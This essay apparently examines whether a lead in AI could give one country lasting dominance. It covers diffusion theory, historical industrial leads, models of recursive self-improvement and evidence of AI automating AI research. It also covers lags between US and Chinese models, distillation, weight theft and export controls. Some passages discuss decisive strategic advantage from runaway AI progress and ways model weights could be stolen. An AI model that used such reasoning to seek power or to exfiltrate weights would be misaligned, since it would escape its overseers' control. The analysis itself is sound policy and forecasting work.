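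In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, published in the journal *Asia Policy*, Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) mostly welcome the shift of attention in Ding's book from invention to diffusion. Daniel Drezner objects that the theory is of little use in advance, because nobody can be sure which technologies will prove general-purpose until they have spread. In his reply, Ding points to researchers who estimate this early by counting how many different fields of patents refer to a technology. Such a count may identify candidates, but it can't show that a technology will raise productivity.

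Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics". Spreading a technology creates losers as well as winners, and a politician gets little credit for a policy whose benefits arrive in thirty years. Ding accepts that this is a gap. He suggests that support for a single industry is easier to win than support for better technical education, because the industry's beneficiaries are few and organized, while education benefits millions of people who do not lobby for it.

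Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask how anyone could tell a good training system from a bad one without first knowing which country succeeded. They also note that a country can be excellent at spreading technology without becoming a dominant power. Productivity supports military power, but a country can also be militarily strong without being the most productive. Germany in 1914 was less productive than Britain and had fewer dreadnoughts, yet Britain, France, Russia and eventually the United States needed four years to defeat it and its allies.

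David Kang, the fourth critic, thinks Japan was too small. He wrote that it had about a third of America's population, but it had about half. Ding replied that in the early 1990s Japan's output per head reached about 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. These figures must be in different prices, because a country with half of America's population and 85 per cent of its output per head would have only about two-fifths of its total output. The 71 per cent figure reflects the very strong yen of 1995.

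Kang is right that Japan would have had to become about twice as productive as the United States to match it in size. China, with four times America's population, can match it with a quarter of America's output per head. Ding says China's economy is about 65 per cent as large as America's, which is the figure at market exchange rates. Adjusted for China's lower prices, it is already larger than America's. Ding prefers a measure that combines size with output per head, because a large, poor population uses up much of what it produces. That is a good reason not to treat China as America's equal on size alone, but Japan is still a poor test of whether diffusion decides who leads.

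### How Britain guarded its lead

British governments tried for more than a century to stop their technology from leaving the country. From 1719, Parliament punished people who recruited skilled metalworkers, clockmakers and wool workers for foreign employers. An artisan who ignored an official order to come home could lose his property and his rights as a subject. By the 1780s, the laws also covered textile workers and banned the export of many tools and machines.

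British restrictions did not stop textile machines from spreading. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, a Rhineland merchant, opened a water-powered cotton mill near Düsseldorf in the early 1780s, about a dozen years after Richard Arkwright built the first successful one at Cromford in Derbyshire. Brügelmann named the site after Cromford. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire mill, sailed to America in 1789 and had Arkwright-style machines running in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, was building wool-spinning machinery in what is now Belgium by about 1800.

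Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824 and lifted the remaining ban on machine exports in 1843, partly because British machine makers wanted foreign orders. Ding sees a similar mistake in American export controls on advanced AI chips, which he thinks are based on the idea that a country can lead by monopolizing innovations. The comparison is imperfect because Slater could memorize the design of a spinning frame, and nobody could do that for a modern chip factory.

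Other countries copied Britain's machines within a generation, but Britain stayed ahead for much longer. The table uses estimates from the economic historian Angus Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy* (2007). It gives each country's share of world output, followed by its output per head in dollars at 1990 prices. His figures for 1820 are rough, and later researchers have revised many of them.

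| Year | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 5.2%; $1,706 | 1.8%; $1,257 | 32.9%; $600 |
| 1870 | 9.0%; $3,190 | 8.8%; $2,445 | 17.1%; $530 |
| 1913 | 8.2%; $4,921 | 18.9%; $5,301 | 8.8%; $552 |
| 1950 | 6.5%; $6,939 | 27.3%; $9,561 | 4.6%; $448 |

The length of Britain's lead depends on the measure. The United States passed it in total output in the early 1870s, mainly because the American population was growing fast. Britain stayed ahead of the United States in output per head until the first years of the twentieth century and was still well ahead of Germany in 1913. Its lead was widest in manufacturing. Paul Bairoch, another economic historian, estimated that Britain made about 23 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 1880 and 14 per cent in 1913.

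Britain was the most productive of the large economies for most of the nineteenth century, but it never produced much more than 9 per cent of the world's output, which was too little to dominate the other great powers.

The same lead was decisive against countries that had not industrialized. In 1820 China had about six times Britain's total output, but in the Opium War of 1839–42 a small British force with steam-powered gunboats defeated China and forced it to give up Hong Kong and open five ports. China's large output came from hundreds of millions of poor farmers, and the Qing government could turn little of it into modern weapons.

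### The "Great Divergence" comparison

Historians call the widening gap between industrial countries and the rest of the world the **Great Divergence**. On Maddison's figures, Britain produced about three times as much per head as China in 1820 and about nine times as much in 1913. In January 2026 the White House Council of Economic Advisers published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, which asks whether AI will cause a second divergence but gives no firm answer. It notes that some growth models predict explosive growth if AI can do everything people can, but otherwise leaves that possibility aside and concentrates on what economists can measure now.

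Estimates of how much AI will raise output vary widely. Daron Acemoglu expects it to raise American output by between 0.9 and 1.6 per cent over ten years, while Goldman Sachs expects a 7 per cent rise in world output. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements put the American gain at 20 to 45 per cent. One study estimates that the earlier revolution in information technology raised American output by about 14 per cent.

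Recent AI-related investment does not support the Council's claim that the lowest estimates already look too low. That investment added to American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, but spending on data centres counts towards GDP while firms are building them, even if the finished buildings never make anyone more productive. Acemoglu estimated the productivity gains, which the Council's figure excludes, as the Council notes in a footnote.

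Most of these estimates are not small by the standards of the Industrial Revolution. British output per head grew by only a little more than 1 per cent a year between 1820 and 1913. A gain of 7 per cent per decade would roughly double an economy in a century. The gap between Britain and China became so wide in the nineteenth century because Britain's modest growth continued for generations while output per head in China fell.

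A second Great Divergence, between the United States and China, would therefore happen only if China failed to adopt AI for several decades. The Council of Economic Advisers gives little reason to expect that. It cites a Microsoft report in which seven countries had models among the world's top 200, and the last of them, Israel, was only 11 months behind the United States. China ranks second on most of the Council's measures. The United States has far more computing power and private AI investment ($109 billion in 2024, against China's $9 billion). But China builds its own models, factories and drones, so its position is much closer to Germany's in 1900 than to its own in 1840.

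The comparison with past industrial revolutions is more worrying for poorer countries. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, partly for lack of electricity. Some economists also expect AI and robots to replace mostly unskilled labour, which is the main thing poor countries have to sell. If so, AI could widen the gap between rich and poor countries without giving any one rich country a lead over the others.

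### AI in American and Chinese firms

Ding's theory emphasizes how many firms use AI and how much they change to use it. Surveys differ widely on the share of firms using AI. The US Census Bureau found that about 10 per cent of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2025, up from less than 4 per cent two years earlier. Another survey found that 78 per cent of organizations used AI in 2024. The Census Bureau samples businesses of every size, most of them small, while the other survey questions managers, mostly at larger organizations.

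The Census Bureau has since broadened its question to cover AI in any part of a business. The share of American firms answering yes to that question rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Growth is quick, but nearly four in five firms still do not report using AI.

Comparable figures for China are scarce. In a survey of business decision-makers published by the software company SAS in 2024, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents and 65 per cent of Americans said their organizations used generative AI. Chinese officials have reported that more than 30 per cent of the country's manufacturers with annual sales of about $3 million or more use AI. Neither figure can be compared with the American Census figures, which cover different kinds of firm, but both suggest that China is not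 far behind.

The Chinese government is pushing for much wider use of AI. Under its "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council set out in August 2025, smart devices, AI agents and similar applications are to reach a penetration rate above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Chinese leaders have thus adopted something close to Ding's view that spreading AI matters more than inventing it, although penetration targets reward officials for the number of installations, whether or not they are useful. Ding gives the example of hospitals that announce they have integrated DeepSeek when, in his view, it is "really just a publicity stunt".

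He also doubts that the Communist Party can direct this kind of change. Central planning works for high-speed rail, which one state company can build, but a general-purpose technology has to suit millions of small firms with different needs. The Soviet Union was good at some kinds of invention but did not spread them well. China has done better than the Soviet comparison suggests. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went into Chinese factories, according to the International Federation of Robotics, and most of those factories belong to companies that compete hard for customers.

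Ding expects the United States to lead in spreading AI, mainly because of its universities. He counted 159 American universities that meet a low minimum standard for training AI engineers, against 29 in China. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because it ignores how many students each university teaches, and hundreds of Chinese universities have opened AI degree courses since 2018. American firms have been buying business software and hiring programmers for longer, which should make it easier for them to adopt AI. The evidence so far suggests that the United States has a modest advantage in adopting AI in offices, and that China perhaps has one in factories.

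The lag for AI is harder to judge. Ding dates the present kind of AI from 2012, when a system called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In 2025 he said he did not expect a huge effect on productivity in any country before 2030. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception because it could drive its own spread. AI agents can already write the software that connects them to a firm's records, whereas people had to redesign factories to use electric motors. But AI cannot yet settle who is liable for a wrong diagnosis or persuade workers to accept new jobs. Even if the lag fell from four decades to one, a rival whose models were 12 to 24 months behind would have most of that decade to catch up in using them.

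## Whether a small lead in AI would grow

A country 12 to 24 months behind in AI has time to catch up only if the gap stays about the same size. People who expect a decisive lead usually think the gap would widen, because the leader could use its AI to build better AI while its rivals still relied mostly on human researchers. If they are right, a small initial lead could grow into a wide enough gap to meet the first of the four conditions.

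### How AI could speed up its own progress

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "**intelligence explosion**" would unquestionably follow. People now use the term for a period in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, and so on at a rising rate.

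Good left out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. The economist Charles Jones built a model of that problem in 1995, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent work applies it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing, and let L be the amount of research labour. Efficiency then improves at the rate

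dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate of A falls over time.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in step with A, and the right-hand side becomes a constant times A^(1+λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. In the long run, efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research input, so progress accelerates if each doubling of input more than doubles what AI can do with the same chips.

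For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, a doubling of research input yields one and a half doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the values are swapped, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before.

This simple model ignores the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing on experiments and only 10 per cent on the final training of its models. If AI labour and experiments contribute equally to research, and the supply of chips for experiments is fixed, doubling AI labour raises research input by only 41 per cent. Each doubling of research input then has to yield two doublings of efficiency, instead of one, to keep progress accelerating.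 If experiments are harder to replace with AI labour than this assumes, each doubling has to yield even more. Nobody has a good measurement of how easily AI labour can replace experiments.

Training models also requires chips. Better algorithms have improved the largest models by about 2.5 times a year and small ones by about 1.5 times, so some improvements may be of little use until a company can afford a larger training run. More capable AI also earns money to buy more chips, but that loop is slower because factories and power stations take time to build and planning disputes delay projects. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

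### From a head start to a decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of progress as optimization power, the skilled effort going into improving the system, divided by recalcitrance, how hard the system is to improve. Once the AI supplies most of the effort, each improvement increases optimization power, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. In a fast takeoff, AI would go from roughly human ability to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days, so even a short lead could be decisive. A moderate takeoff would take months or years, and a slow one decades or longer. He thought a takeoff would probably be explosive, but he had to estimate recalcitrance by argument because there was nothing to measure.

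If takeoff is slow, the leader's position is much weaker. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to leave several powerful AI developers, partly because competitors would have time to catch up and partly because the leader would probably license copies of its system to others.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became a prominent AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that a leader could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress was gradual. He started from a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo reasoned that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of thirty years earlier. He thought Germany in 1939, for example, would have beaten the world's combined forces of 1910. If events move 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of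 four months to three years should give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did then, and leads of that size are common in technology. He also thought the leading project could keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones, which would lengthen its lead.

Kokotajlo later said that his original argument was wrong because it confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks, as a lead in AI would if most discoveries were public. He still thought a decisive advantage was plausible if a single company did about 30 per cent of the important research when the acceleration began. Christiano agreed that a major country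 could pull ahead and win a war easily but doubted that a company could do so.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which he put at 20 to 30 years, even against a nuclear-armed rival. He expected billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thought "a lead of mere months" might be enough after a rapid intelligence explosion, because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far better.

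At the rate Aschenbrenner expects, about a century of progress per decade, a one-year lead is worth about ten years of ordinary progress. Only a lead of two or three years would match the technology gap in the Gulf War, where the opponent was weak anyway. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow a leader down, but he thinks military dominance would not require any "godlike" advances.

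*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of views it calls the dominance doctrine, which often includes the belief that once AI does the research, any gap can only grow. It quotes a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That prediction could still come true, but there was little sign of it early in 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put DeepSeek's model only 79 points behind the leader in March, on a rating based on users' votes. By the usual formula for such ratings, users would prefer the leading model about 61 per cent of the time. However, users' votes are a poor guide to which model does better research.

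### What a few months are worth

Suppose AI capability doubles every D months and the leader is t months ahead of a follower on the same path. The leader's capability is then 2^(t/D) times the follower's.

| Lead | Doubling every 4 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 12 months | 8 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 24 months | 64 | 4,096 | about 17 million |

The four-month column is close to the recent pace on one measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says this length has been doubling roughly every four months.

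If AI capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader stays ahead by the same factor, whether that is 2 or 8. The factor rises if the doubling time falls and the follower's lag does not shrink in proportion. For example, suppose the follower is four months behind and the doubling time drops from four months to one. If the follower has to go through every stage by its own efforts, it stays four months behind and the factor rises from 2 to 16. If the doubling time fell because of discoveries that both sides share, the follower covers the missing ground four times as fast, so its lag shrinks to one month and the factor stays at 2. Kokotajlo had overlooked this second case. The lag can also grow, for instance if the leader has far more chips, because the follower then progresses more slowly.

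Ord's paper gives a reason to doubt that doubling times would keep falling. He calls the time it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time. Equations that treat progress as continuous can produce infinite growth by a fixed date. Ord shows that if progress comes in steps, as when a company trains one model after another, this can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough, however large each step is. Designing a new way of training a model takes months and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades, so he expects generation times to stop falling at some minimum. Growth would then settle into a very fast but steady pace and eventually level off at some ceiling.

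A ceiling on AI capability would let the follower catch up. Suppose the leader is four months ahead when the time its AI takes to double in capability falls from four months to one. Its AI improves 64-fold over six months and then stops improving, and the follower goes through the same burst four months later. The leader starts with twice the follower's capability, has 16 times as much by month four, and keeps that advantage until month six. By month ten the two are equal. The leader would have had those ten months to turn its advantage into something more lasting, and it would have longer if the ceiling were higher.

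The size of a lead in AI depends on the scale used to measure it, so a factor of 16 does not measure how much more powerful a country is. Chess ratings, for example, are the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same progress looks steady in ratings and exponential in odds. On METR's scale, a factor of 16 means handling tasks 16 times as long, such as 256 hours of work instead of 16. That could help enormously in finding a weakness in an enemy's computer network that the enemy's own AI would miss, but much less in building missiles, which depends on factories. For many military purposes, a weaker system may be good enough, in which case a better one adds little.

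### Whether the loop is already accelerating

Most of the evidence on AI doing AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. It also reported that in April Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the models of 2025.

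These gains have so far had a smaller effect on the pace of research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not think AI had doubled the pace. Yet its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives part of the reason, which is that people have to review all that code and cannot keep up. Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a job is limited by the share of time that part takes. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project still takes half its original time.

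OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September 2026 in *Research acceleration*. By its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows that the typical OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. That spending reflects how heavily researchers use the tools, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries.

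METR ran an independent test on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had cut the training time 33-fold in 82 steps. METR estimated that by then each further 1 per cent speed-up took about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models the same task, with a highly optimized version to start from and up to $10,000 to spend. At the human rate, that budget would buy a speed-up of about 4 per cent, but The Decoder reports that the AI agents made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots picking the low-hanging fruit, and the result fits that view. The contest is narrow, though, and people had already made the easy gains.

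Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make research at least 15 per cent more productive, based on how fast research input and software efficiency have grown and how much better software raises the score. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the required 15 per cent, and the economists think even that figure is exaggerated.

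The economists assume that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. With that figure and the same growth in research input, the threshold for a sustained acceleration drops to about 7 per cent a point, which Anthropic's fourfold gain would pass. But in a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 per cent a point, which is too little on either assumption. The feedback is probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though the exact numbers are very uncertain. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call their estimates "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration. The average over 16 points may also hide a recent rise, since newer models seem to help researchers far more than older ones did.

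The speed of AI progress is weak evidence about whether a small lead would grow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the reproduction number from epidemiology to AI. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one other. AI progress can be fast while this number is below one, for example because companies are spending more money, and the number can pass one before anyone notices progress accelerating.

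Experts disagree. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the typical respondent gave about even odds that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years. In August 2025, before most of the evidence above, a small group of experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029, while experienced forecasters gave 8 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent.

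### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become many times more intelligent than people. His main objection is that the claim's defenders have not justified the growth rates they assume. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts his paper among what may be the strongest arguments against the claim.

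Thorstad points out that good ideas become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years for half a century, but by the 2010s it took about 18 times as many researchers to keep that up as in the early 1970s. Defenders reply that their model already includes this growing difficulty as β. In the chip industry the number of researchers grew only as fast as companies could hire, whereas AI researchers would multiply each time the software improved. That answers the objection in principle, but λ/β still has to be measured.

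Thorstad also argues that research depends on many things at once and moves only as fast as the slowest of them. Those who expect a lead to grow can reply that a leader with more revenue would buy more of whatever is scarce, as AI companies are doing with chips. For now the evidence supports Thorstad, since an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output has less than doubled its research speed.

Ord agrees that physical limits on chips and energy would eventually stop the process, but AI could far exceed human ability and become very powerful before reaching them. Ord also lists nearer limits, such as a lack of training data on skills that people rarely write down. A nearer limit would close any gap between countries sooner.

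Thorstad's other objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady gains in performance. Chess ratings, for example, have climbed by similar amounts each decade. Ord's point about scales weakens this argument, because a steady rise in ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. But it also weakens the case for an explosion, since growth that is explosive on one scale may be gradual on another, and no existing scale measures what one country could do to another.

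Thorstad is right that people who predict an explosion bear the burden of proof. But a country could gain a lot from a smaller speed-up. Ord notes that AI might make research ten times as fast without accelerating it further, which would fit a decade of ordinary progress into a year. A four-month lead would then equal 40 months of ordinary progress, until the rival's research sped up too. At the less than twofold speed-up Anthropic reports, the same lead would equal less than eight months.

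## How quickly rivals copy AI advances

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from an American company, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles the index. Even the longest lag is much shorter than the four years the Soviet Union took to match the American atomic bomb.

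A seven-month lead could still matter if AI came to improve much faster. At METR's recent doubling time of about four months, the leader's AI could handle tasks about three times as long as the rival's could. If the doubling time fell to one month and the rival stayed seven months behind, the leader's AI could handle tasks 128 times as long. Whether the rival would stay that far behind depends on how it learns what the leader has done.

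### The lag so far

Most of the leading Chinese models are **open-weight**, meaning anyone can download their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run or change the model. The leading American models are closed, so customers can only send them requests over the internet. Researchers therefore often use the gap between open and closed models as a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States.

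Two government bodies also measure the gap. The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well models can attack computer networks, and reported its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests general ability as well.

| Measurement | Models behind | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models | General | 3 |
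| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models | General | 4 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | about 8 |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai | General | about 6 |
| AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, also from Z.ai | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

These figures show no clear trend. The gap has lengthened slightly since 2025 on Epoch AI's general measure, but on AISI's cyber measure it has shortened from the 6 to 10 months found for the open models of January to September 2025. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China has kept trailing in evaluations while Americans have kept describing it as catching up. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

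Estimates of the gap differ partly because they rely on different tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models for public tests. However, private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse and so exaggerate the gap.

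Rivals look closest to the leader when models are rated by users' votes. The law professor Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), cites Stanford's AI Index for the claim that the American lead fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. These percentages mean little because the rating scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentages without any model changing. The gap in points is easier to interpret. In the Index's 2026 edition, the top American model was 39 points ahead of the top Chinese one, which implies that users would prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time.

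### What a small gap in scores can hide

Even the lag in months depends on which earlier model researchers use for comparison. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a follower rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier leader, because companies release models every few weeks or months. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 in November. Moonshot's lag was therefore more than eight months measured against GPT-5, but only five measured against Gemini 3 Pro. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score ran from 148 to 159, a range that includes even the score of GPT-5.5, the much stronger model that OpenAI released three days later.

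A follower can match a fairly recent model and still be far behind the newest. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score, matching GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) adds that the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag is how long the follower took to reach 51, and nobody could know how long it would take to gain the other nine points.

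Combined scores also hide differences between skills, as Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.2 and found its cyber ability in a similar range to that of American models from a few months earlier, but the model was less reliable. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that in one set of long attacks, it often got through the early stages but never reached the end.

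Similar test scores can also hide a difference in computing power. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, nearly six months after GPT-5 scored 150.0. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train its model, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If software becomes three to ten times as efficient each year, general progress over those months would explain a factor of two or three. The remaining factor of four to seven would have had to come from elsewhere, perhaps from learning from stronger models or tuning Kimi for the tests. Even with that saving, Moonshot had far fewer chips than OpenAI for running experiments and serving customers.

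### How an advance reaches rivals

Knowing that something is possible helps rivals copy it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model, yet DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months despite limited public information.

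Even a rival that knew all of the leader's methods would not catch up immediately, because a training run might take three months and the leader would keep working in the meantime. Chinese companies still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could simply copy American methods. Ideas also flow from China to the United States, because American researchers read DeepSeek's papers.

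Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent, used to work for OpenAI. Companies rarely publish their failed experiments, so a new colleague who can describe them can save a team months of work. But few people leave the leading American companies for China. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for differences in prices, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. This could change, since China trains close to half of the world's top AI researchers, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations.

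In **distillation**, as the AI industry now loosely uses the word, a company sends a rival's stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, without seeing the rival's weights or code. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in this way, while about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1.

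Epoch AI thinks distillation best explains how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close to them. It guesses that the method can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings shrink as the copy gets smaller. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on a hard mathematics competition, a distilled model of nearly the same size scored 72.6 per cent, and one about 25 times smaller than R1 scored 28.9 per cent. Distillation also works poorly for long tasks, which models learn largely by trial and error in simulated environments. A leader can prevent it altogether by keeping its best model to itself.

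When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can use the advance at once. American companies seldom do this with their strongest models, so open weights mainly spread Chinese advances to everyone else. Outsiders can also improve a published base model by training it further, which is how Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 from its own existing base model, according to Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The hardware needed to run a model of a given ability also gets cheaper. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer's graphics card match the best models of a year or less before.

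A rival could copy a model even faster by stealing its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to transfer over a gigabit connection. The thief would have an exact copy but not the data or methods used to make it, and would have to steal again when the next model came out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American policy institute RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a company's weights. The publicly known cases are less dramatic. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files, mostly about chips and data centres, over about a year while secretly working for Chinese companies.

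A rival with enough computing power may be able to match an advance without copying it, because the leading companies train similar models on similar data and often reach the same ability within weeks of each other. Chinese companies have been less able to do this because they have far fewer chips.

### What chip export controls have done

In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment used to make them. ChatGPT was released a month later. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how Chinese developers, facing both, soon turned to open-weight models. Publishing weights suits a company that is short of chips because its users run the model on their own hardware.

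In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China had 15 per cent, according to Segal. That year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The controls are only part of the reason for this gap, because American AI companies also attract far more investment and would probably have more chips even without them.

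Yet the controls have not obviously lengthened China's lag. Epoch AI thinks the lag has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has not grown much. The early rules still let Nvidia sell a slower chip designed for the Chinese market, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips. The US government banned that chip in October 2023, but Chinese companies can still smuggle chips in or rent computing power abroad. Even so, DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money, and Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as saying that the gap may actually be widening.

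Epoch AI thinks China's lag is unlikely to shrink much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips and China cannot quickly replace the chips it lacks. After that, the lag depends on what Chinese chip factories can produce. Export controls may already be holding China back more than the rankings suggest, because a shortage of chips limits how many people can use a model even when its best score is competitive.

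### The cyber test case

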